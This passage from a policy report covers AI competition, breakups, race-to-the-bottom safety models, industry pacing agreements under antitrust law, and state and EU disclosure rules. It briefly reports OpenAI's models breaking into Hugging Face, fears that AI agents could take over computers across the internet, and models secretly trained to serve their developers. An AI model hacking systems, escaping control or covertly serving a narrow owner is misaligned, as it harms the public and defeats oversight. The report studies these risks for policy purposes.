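Barnett sees little sign of this in AI because the contracts are rarely exclusive. OpenAI at first had to use Microsoft's cloud. In January 2025 that requirement was reduced to offering Microsoft the business first, and in October 2025 it ended. OpenAI has since bought computing power from Google, Oracle and others. This is good evidence that a cloud company can't easily keep a leading developer from using its rivals, but weak evidence of how a leading developer will treat a small application company.

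Of the four complaints, favouritism is the most directly linked to ownership, because a developer that owns no applications has none of its own to favour. An official can look for the link by comparing the terms the developer gives to customers of similar size. If only those that compete with its own products get worse terms, ownership is probably the reason.

### Many services failing together

If hundreds of applications run on one model, they all share its flaws. Narechania and Sitaraman imagine a medical model whose plausible errors lead to the same wrong diagnosis again and again. An outage at a cloud company similarly affects many customers at once, and they often can't restart their systems on another cloud. The US Treasury has examined this risk and warned in 2023 that an incident at one cloud company could affect many financial firms at once, while the examples for models are still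 hypothetical.

This harm comes from dependence on one supplier, whatever else that supplier owns. If a court made Google sell Gemini, just as many applications would rely on Gemini the next day. Splitting a developer in two would not help either until the new companies had trained different models. Requiring hospitals and banks to keep a second supplier ready would address the problem more directly. Whether concentration also makes developers less careful about severe risks is a separate question.

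### Political influence

Large companies can pay for lobbying that weakens a bill or keeps it off the agenda, and they lobby on tax and labour law as well as on their own industry. Their owners also have influence through their wealth. Narechania and Sitaraman cite research on American politics that found that when the wealthy and the majority disagree, the majority's views have essentially no effect on policy. They also see a danger specific to AI, because a few companies could influence what people read and discuss if most information passes through their models.

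Regulators may also come to depend on a company to understand its technology. A company that says its chips and cloud service work best together may be right, or it may be protecting its profits, and Narechania and Sitaraman admit that the two are hard to tell apart. They think a regulator with technical expertise and the power to collect information from the company might still find the right response.

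The research on lobbying and wealth covers politics in general and doesn't show that a few large AI companies have more influence than many smaller ones with a good trade association would. A breakup would also leave the same shareholders with much the same wealth. It could still reduce their influence if the new companies had different interests, as an independent cloud company and a model developer might when a bill affected the price of computing power. Political influence therefore strengthens a case for a breakup based on other harms, but it is a weak reason for one by itself.

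### The argument for acting early

Narechania and Sitaraman want lawmakers to set structural rules before anyone has proved these harms. They reject the objection that AI changes too fast to regulate, arguing that the industry changes much more slowly than the technology. New models appear every few months, but the cost of chips, data centres and training keeps the number of suppliers small. Two years later, their argument looks right for chips and cloud computing, where the same companies still lead, but less convincing for models, where Google fell behind and then caught up.

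They also invoke the Collingridge dilemma, named after a writer on technology policy. When a technology is new, governments know too little to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, the industry has the political power to stop them.

They think competition law is too slow to fill the gap. A case takes years and deals with one company at a time, and the customers who could sue often depend on the defendant for supplies. US courts have also made such cases harder to win. When rival internet providers sued AT&T over the price it charged them to use its lines, the Supreme Court held that AT&T had no duty to treat them as well as its own internet business.

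Narechania and Sitaraman argue that such rules would not slow innovation. They credit the rapid growth of internet applications partly to rules that separated those applications from the companies carrying internet traffic and stopped those companies from discriminating. But they would accept rules lighter than separation between chips and cloud services for now, because those two layers may work better under one owner.

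### The argument for waiting

Barnett replies that technology companies often lose their lead quickly. Cisco was the world's most valuable company in March 2000, and Nokia and BlackBerry led the mobile phone market until the iPhone and Android arrived. Some of these examples are weaker evidence than they seem. The share of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71 per cent in 2014–15 to 32 per cent in 2022, but the share using Instagram, which has the same owner, rose from 52 to 62 per cent. Apple and Google, which displaced Nokia and BlackBerry, have dominated phone software ever since.

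Barnett's argument about investment is stronger. Developing a leading model costs billions of dollars, and venture capital funds may be unwilling to risk that much. OpenAI got about $13 billion from Microsoft instead. Barnett expects that if regulators obstruct such deals, there will be fewer independent developers and more models built inside the big platforms, which would make the industry more concentrated.

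This is a good reason not to ban such investments, but a weaker reason to reject a separation rule. A rule that stopped Amazon from owning a developer could still let it lend money to one or sign a long supply contract with one. The rule would remove one attraction of investing, the chance to buy the winner later, so companies would probably invest somewhat less.

Waiting costs least where leads are short, so Barnett's advice suits models best. It suits chips and cloud computing less well.

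### A test for a breakup

An official can justify a breakup if four conditions hold:

1. The harm is serious. It affects many people or businesses, and they have no good way to avoid it.
2. It follows from ownership. Without the business in question, the company would lack the motive or the power to cause the harm.
3. A lesser measure, such as a fine or an equal-treatment rule, would not cure it.
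4. The breakup would cost less than the harm it ends, counting disruption and lost investment.

The coding tool Cursor, which lets users choose among several companies' models, is a well-documented case for testing this. In August 2026 SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion. OpenAI, which sells a rival coding tool called Codex, then gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the longest notice its contract allowed, about two and a half months, and would not supply its next model, Astra, at all.

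The harm appears moderate. Cursor had other models to offer, including Grok 4.5, which it had launched with SpaceX's AI business in July. Its users could also reach OpenAI's models through their own accounts, although several of Cursor's most convenient features don't work that way, according to the newsletter article *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026). A start-up without a rich parent company would suffer more.

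OpenAI's ownership of Codex was probably not the main reason it decided to stop supplying Cursor. OpenAI had supplied Cursor while competing with it, and gave notice only after SpaceX, a rival model developer, bought it. Without Codex, OpenAI would still compete with Grok and might still have refused to supply Cursor. Anthropic likewise cut off Windsurf after reports that OpenAI might buy it. Ramzanali and Wheeler had warned in May 2026 that an owner of both Cursor and Grok would have reason to make each favour the other. A general ban on owning both models and applications would have stopped SpaceX from buying Cursor, but so would blocking that one purchase.

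Governments have not yet tried the lesser measures. The EU's rules on switching cloud providers help customers leave a supplier, but Constantin notes that they don't protect customers whose supplier drops them. Lawmakers could require longer notice, or make a provider prove a breach of contract before it ends supply. Under the second rule, OpenAI would have to show that its past disputes with Musk's companies justified cutting off Cursor.

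Separating OpenAI's models from its applications would mean splitting ChatGPT from the model that runs it, which is a lot to give up for a remedy that might not have kept Cursor supplied with models. The case for a breakup would be much stronger if the leading developers started cutting off application companies that had no ties to a rival model, and continued after a law prohibited it.

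## Competition, safety and agreements between rival AI companies

The usual argument for breaking up a company is that customers gain from more competition. If AI can also cause a disaster, officials have to consider whether breaking up an AI developer would make a disaster more likely. More competition may lead a company to skip safety tests to stay ahead of its rivals, but a company with no rivals may become too powerful for anyone to control.

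### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the first worry in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and the winner takes everything. The model has four steps:

1. Chance gives each team a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The highest score wins.
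4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that harms everyone.

A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0, a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

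Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, the cut does harm only if that team wins, and its chance of winning is 1/n when there are n teams. The cut also improves its chance of winning, by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. The team stops cutting when the cost and the benefit are equal:

1/n = (s × e)/μ, so s = μ/(n × e), up to a maximum of 1

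Safety falls as n rises, because each team is less likely to be the one whose precautions matter.

If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses a safety level s = c/((n − 1)e + 1), so weaker teams take bigger risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team could overtake by dropping its own level to just under 0.2, but its payoff would then be about 0.2, no better than the 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 it gets by letting the leader win. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would overtake.

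With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 6 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 67% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 76% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 72% |

The race is more dangerous when teams have any information than when they have none, and adding teams raises the risk in every row. But adding teams can lower the risk when teams hardly mind losing. If e is 0.05 and each team knows its own capability, going from two teams to six lowers the risk from 37 to 31 per cent, because the best of six teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two and can therefore take more precautions.

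The model suggests that horizontal breakups could reduce safety. If a court split the leading developer into two equally capable companies, and everyone knew they were equal, neither would have a lead and both would choose no safety at all. Vertical separation adds no team to the race, since Gemini would have the same rivals whether or not Google owned it. Forcing companies to sell their stakes in each other could still make the race less safe. Because Google owns part of Anthropic, it loses less if Anthropic wins. Selling the stake would increase that loss, which the model represents as e.

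### What later models change

In *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2020) argue that only the strongest teams enter, because every team pays for its research whether or not it wins. If this is right and a court created six frontier developers, only two or three might soon remain. They suggest taxing AI to reduce the prize for winning, and using government purchasing to reward cooperation.

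*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) models AI developers who copy whichever strategy has worked best for others. If cutting corners on safety is likely enough to ruin the company that does it, developers choose safety without regulation. If the risk is very small, everyone gains from speed. Regulation is useful between these extremes, where each developer gains by cutting corners but all would be better off if none did.

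The original finding about information has not held up well. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that publishing capabilities leads teams to take more risks if they discover they are close and fewer if they discover they are far apart. So officials have no general reason to keep test results secret for fear of speeding up the race.

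In the 2013 model, precautions bring no commercial benefit, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes they can. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Such pressure probably works best for dangers that staff and customers can see. It is weaker for a disaster that would mostly hurt other people, and Amodei accepts that competition also pushes companies to cut corners.

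### How the number of companies affects risk

Even if competition did not change how companies behave, having more of them could raise the chance of a disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that each company has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing one in a given year. The chance that at least one of n companies does so is 1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ, which is about 4 per cent for two companies and 11 per cent for six. Six companies would be as safe as two only if each cut its own risk to about 0.67 per cent, a third of the original. The race model suggests that their risks would rise instead.

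This calculation assumes that the companies fail for unrelated reasons. In practice they use similar training methods, hire each other's staff and rent computing power from the same few suppliers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that less severe incidents similar to the Hugging Face break-in have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If a single flaw would make every company fail in the same year, the risk is 2 per cent however many companies there are. An extra company adds less to the total risk the more causes of failure it shares with the others.

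The calculation also assumes that a new company carries the same risk as an old one. If the danger comes mainly from the computing power used for risky research, two halves of OpenAI might each carry half of its risk. A breakup would then leave the total about the same, unless both halves began to use as much computing power as the original company. Each half would also need copies of the trained models, which would give thieves more places to steal them from.

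### The danger of a single dominant developer

In the race model, a large lead is safer because a company far ahead of all others has time for safety work. But the model assumes that a safe AI is harmless whoever owns it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) challenge that assumption in *AI-Enabled Coups*. In the past, anyone who seized power needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that can do their work remove this obstacle. The danger is greatest if a few people control the most capable systems, or if developers secretly train a model to serve them while it works for the government or the army, in which case the AI would be doing exactly what its owner wanted.

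A second developer of similar ability offers some protection, because the government can use the second company's models to inspect the first company's or to defend against them. Suppose that each year every developer has a 2 per cent chance of causing an accident, and a lone developer also has a 5 per cent chance of gaining uncontrollable power. If one strong rival removes the second danger, the total risk falls from about 7 per cent to 4 per cent. With six developers it would be 11 per cent, because the extra companies add accident risk but no further protection. The two developers must also be independent, since a common owner or an alliance would remove the protection.

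The calculation suggests that the first rival matters much more than the sixth, but its numbers are invented, so it cannot give the ideal number of developers. About four companies are at the frontier today, so the fear of a single dominant developer is a better reason to block a merger between two of them than to break one up. That would change if one company pulled far ahead of the others.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down together

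Some developers would rather agree to slow the race. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when companies in a given country or group of countries may develop AI above a specified level of capability.

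Amodei took up the idea in September. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, largely because AI systems now help build their successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. His second was that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents behaving the same way could take over computers across the whole internet.

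His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check that the other complies.

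Under this plan, companies would continue training models but would have to take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are advanced enough to show researchers what goes wrong.

Competition law becomes a problem at the second step. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested the government could provide this support through a standards body or waivers.

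The proposal leaves open how anyone would measure or enforce the pace. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows what that means". A limit on computing power, a delay before release and a ban on letting AI run its own research would each affect companies differently, so an official could not judge the effect on competition without knowing which measure was chosen.

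### How companies and officials responded

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both reacted favourably. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. He did not expect to need a waiver. Airlines may already share sensitive safety information, and under President Obama the government confirmed that companies may exchange information to defend against cyberattacks.

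Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name" and accused the leading companies of using fear to write rules for everyone else. Karpf agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself, especially when Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler also doubts that the companies can be left to decide.

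FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because the regulation could keep new competitors out. Attorney General Todd Blanche declined to prejudge an exemption before consulting the rest of the administration.

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei welcomed the accord's support for steps like embedded evaluators, but in November he proposed legislation that would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and control the pace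 of frontier development more generally.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. A plaintiff first has to prove that separate companies made an agreement. Anthropic would not violate section 1 by slowing its AI development alone, and neither would several companies that each slowed down for their own reasons.

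Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to restrict output, are illegal "per se", which means the court won't consider any justification. If two bakeries agree to bake less bread, the price goes up just as if they had fixed it. If AI developers agree to delay their next models, customers wait longer for a better product and the developers have less reason to cut the price of the old one.

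*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies these rules to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger and met a safety threshold.

Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

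| Version of the scheme | Legal risk under section 1 |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Uncertain, because one company's failed test still stops another company's work |
| The companies sign a pausing agreement with each other | High, because a court may treat it as a per se illegal restriction of output |

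Firm promises, checks and penalties for cheating would help make a pause work, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. A company that avoids them is legally safer but less sure that its rivals have stopped.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the Sherman Act rests on the view that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, since a catastrophe would hurt many people who never bought their products. It could also help the developers that a pause tied to a failed test would stop only one kind of model until someone fixed it,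 whereas the engineers banned a whole form of competition indefinitely.

The companies might win an antitrust case over their agreement and still regret making it. A private plaintiff who wins receives three times the damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of the agreement.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

A private lawsuit followed within days of Amodei's essay. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), published on 21 September, reports the claim that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. The case's current status is unclear.

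To win, the subscribers would have to prove that the companies made an agreement and that it harmed subscribers, for example by delaying better models that they would have received for the same price. Public essays and friendly replies are weak evidence of an agreement, since a company can praise a proposal without promising anything. The private safety talks that Lehane described could be stronger evidence if notes show that the companies discussed when each planned to release its next model, but talks only about how to test models would do little to help the plaintiffs' case.

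### The Banks and Schiff bill

In July, two months before Amodei's essay, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill on cooperation between AI companies. Its full title gives its purpose as establishing how antitrust law applies to "the sharing of artificial intelligence frontier model risks".

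Senators Banks and Schiff present their bill mainly as protection against China. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) lists the threats of cyberattacks, stolen models and "distillation", in which a company trains a cheap copy of a model on the original's answers. If a foreign company spreads its questions across several American developers, each may see too few to recognise the attack.

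The legislation tracker PolicyRisk reports that the bill's conditional exemption covers limited, coordinated delays or restrictions to address defined AI security risks, as well as the sharing of warnings. The companies would have to give written notice to the assistant attorney general, and the bill limits how they may use what they learn. A court could halt conduct that harms competition or worsens the security risk. The laws against price-fixing and monopolisation would still apply, according to the sponsors' announcement, republished by Capitol Releases.

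The Office of Senator Schiff's one-page summary (2026) calls the protection a "targeted affirmative defense" for companies that cooperate in good faith and only to address a covered risk. A defendant normally has to prove an affirmative defence after being sued, so the companies could still face an expensive case. Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, a related House proposal, says instead that such cooperation "shall not be considered a violation" of antitrust law. This wording protects companies more strongly but gives customers less chance to challenge an agreement that goes too far.

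An article in Just Security supports the Senate bill, noting that Congress gave similar protection to cybersecurity cooperation in 2015. It also argues that pressure to release better models leaves companies less time to build safeguards. But the bill is a poor fit for Amodei's plan, because a general limit on how fast AI may improve does not look like a response to a defined risk, unlike a delay while several developers fix the same stolen password system or dangerous model ability.

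Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). John Thune, the Senate majority leader, warned in September that it would be hard to pass anything on AI safety soon.

### Lawful cooperation without a general exemption

Much safety collaboration needs no antitrust exemption, or needs only clearer guidance. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several kinds of collaboration, including joint testing, reports of accidents and near misses, shared research methods, pooled computing power, common technical standards and pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead suspects that fear of antitrust scrutiny may have kept them from sharing unreleased models,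 even though testing those could prevent more harm.

Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) proposes four changes:

- **Amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act.** It already guarantees joint research projects the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could let in restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, if they are temporary, transparent and open to review.
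- **Copy the 2015 cybersecurity law.** Companies that exchange information about dangerous models would receive an exemption like the one for information about cyberattacks.
- **Issue new guidelines.** The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. New ones could explain when a safety pause would receive the rule of reason.
- **Use business review letters.** A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for its view before starting.

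Guidelines are probably the easiest option to achieve. Although Ferguson is suspicious of exemptions, he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, and the two agencies have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. But neither guidelines nor a review letter would stop a private lawsuit like the subscribers'.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and offer a way to structure safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. They disagree with Felstead over whether the law needs to change, but Felstead also opposes a general exemption and wants conditions that stop companies from using safety as cover for collusion. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) raised a similar question, asking its contributors whether existing principles can already separate genuine safety cooperation from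 collusion.

The critics' main fear is that an exemption would protect the companies that are already ahead. Those companies could write standards that suit their own products, or demand tests that a small company cannot afford. A defender of Anthropic argued on X, in a post archived by the newsletter The Code, that Anthropic wants to slow only the best models and leave those catching up alone. This would help companies like Cohere, but it does not prove that the agreement is harmless, because ordinary cartels often help outsiders too. When the members produce less, outsiders gain customers and buyers pay higher prices. The leaders would also save money if they no longer had to outspend one another on research.

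A law that requires every frontier developer to stop at a given danger threshold would avoid much of this problem. Felstead calls it the cleanest solution, since a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals. Lifland and colleagues also favour starting with domestic regulation, and Amodei's November proposal moves in the same direction. The leading companies could still lobby for a threshold that suits them, but they would have to do so in public, and Congress would decide.

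### Safeguards against a cartel

If Congress does allow agreements between developers, an official could insist on the following conditions:

1. **The agreement names a specific danger and a test for it.** "AI is moving too fast" is too vague, because it could justify delaying any product at any time.
2. **An outside evaluator runs the test and decides when a pause starts and ends.** The companies can pay for the work, but none of them can choose or dismiss the evaluator alone.
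3. **The government receives the full terms before the agreement begins.** The public sees them too, except for details that would help an attacker.
4. **Companies share only what the safety work requires.** They do not discuss prices, customers, wages or sales plans, and the staff who receive a rival's test results do not work on competing products.
5. **Every pause has an end date.** An extension needs new evidence that the danger remains.
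6. **The limits apply only to models that pose the danger.** Smaller developers can keep catching up, and any company can use the safety standards and tests on the same terms as the founders.
7. **The evaluator checks how the companies use the time.** If they cut their research budgets and keep the savings without doing more safety work, the pause looks like a cartel.
8. **A court can end the agreement.** Companies that go beyond its terms lose their protection, and customers can sue them in the normal way.

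These conditions alone would not make a pause effective. A developer outside the agreement could continue, and a member could hide its work from the evaluator. Strict limits on shared information may also make it harder for companies to tell whether rivals are cheating, so the evaluator needs access that the companies do not give each other.

A horizontal breakup would make such an agreement harder to reach, because more companies would have to sign it and more could cheat. Two divisions of one company can agree to pause without breaking section 1, since the law treats them as one business, but the same agreement could be illegal after a breakup. An official who plans to divide a frontier developer should have a binding safety rule ready before the new companies start to compete.

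## Obtaining the companies' plans for managing AI risks

An official who wants to know how a frontier developer limits severe risks can start with the company's website. California requires the largest developers to publish a risk plan, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. But a published plan may leave out the evidence the official most needs, and these laws don't cover some very capable models.

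### The three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a small frontier developer that Google controlled would be classified as large.

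A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework covers ten topics, including:

- the dangerous capabilities the company tests for, and the safeguards it applies when it finds them
- its use of outside evaluators
- how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- the risks of using a model inside the company.

The framework covers only catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading human control. A company that materially changes its framework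 has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

A large developer also publishes a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. Every three months, or on another schedule it chooses, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

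An earlier version of the bill was stricter. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks and transparency reports as the same as California's. However, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, a difference in wording that could help the attorney general challenge a vague plan.

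New York allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. In it, a privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of the company or did in the past five years. A listed company has to name only owners of 50 per cent or more, so Anthropic could have no owners to name once it goes public. The developer must file again if ownership of the model changes hands, as it might if the company were broken up. PolicyRisk puts the fine for a missing or false statement at $1,000 a day.

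Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds an annual independent audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies it as the first state law to require one. Companies must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the framework requirement also starts in 2028, so officials may have to rely on the California version of a company's plan until then.

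### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has placed extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", regardless of the provider's revenue. The Act presumes systemic risk above a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

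The Act requires these providers to test their models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but the safety and security chapter of the code of practice sets out the details of a risk plan. A company that signs the code sends its full Safety and Security Framework to the Commission's AI Office within five working days of adopting it. It also sends a report on each covered model by the time the model goes on the market. The code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

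The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough. A provider that gives incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. For models on the EU market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply. An American official may still be unable to get a full plan from the Commission, because confidentiality rules limit what it can share.

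| Law | Who is covered | What they disclose | To whom, and when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties require revenue above $500 million | Risk plan, report on each new model, internal-use risks, incidents | Plan and model reports to the public; internal-use summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months; incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
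| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus owners | Plan and model reports to the public; the rest to the new state office, with incidents within 72 hours and owners every two years | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | Frontier developers; the audit requires revenue above $500 million | Risk plan, report on each new model, incidents, audit results | Plan, model reports and redacted audits to the public; incidents to the emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
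| EU AI Act and code | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Technical documents and serious incidents; code signatories add a risk plan and model reports | The AI Office, with the plan within five working days and incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU can fine companies far more than the states can. OpenAI had more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025, so an EU fine could have reached about $390 million, while a first violation in any of the three states would have cost it at most $1 million. New York's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

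### Federal proposals and voluntary review

Congress has not yet passed an equivalent law. House proposals in 2026 include the draft Great American AI Act, from June, and the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed on 23 July. The FRONTIER Act would require risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also set national standards to keep rules from varying by state.

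By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell outlined six principles, including mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

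If Congress overrode the state laws with a federal law that required less, officials could lose access to plans they can read today. In a letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to set minimum requirements and let states go further (ARI, 2026).

For now, the federal government's main source of information is the voluntary pre-release testing under the June 2026 executive order. Officials may learn more about a particular model from this testing than from a published plan, but a company with something to hide has the most reason to decline. The coalition makes the same complaint about voluntary transparency in general, saying it reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

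### Information orders and subpoenas

The FTC can compel companies to answer questions even where no AI safety law applies. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order them to file special reports about their business, whether or not it suspects them of breaking the law.

In January 2024 the FTC sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. A year later its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which examined Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. Staff found that the cloud companies had gained rights to a share of revenue, some rights of consultation or control, and commitments from the developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. Few of these details would have appeared in a risk plan. Such terms could make it harder for a developer to change suppliers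 and could give the cloud company sensitive information about a competitor.

The FTC can also order companies to provide information about safety, as it did in September 2025 when it asked seven companies how they tested and monitored the effects of companion chatbots on children. It could similarly order frontier developers to provide their complete risk plans, test results and the board papers behind a decision to release a model. The FTC needs clearance from the White House budget office to put identical questions to ten or more companies, but there are fewer than ten frontier developers. The main drawbacks are that such a study can take a year, as the partnerships study did, and that the FTC generally cannot publish trade secrets.

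Congressional committees can subpoena documents and make executives testify under oath, as long as the inquiry serves a legitimate legislative purpose. Unlike an agency, a committee can publish a document that the company considers a trade secret. But it needs enough votes to issue a subpoena, and a company that refuses to comply may be able to fight the subpoena in court until the next election changes who runs the committee. State legislatures have similar powers that vary by state.

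### Securities filings

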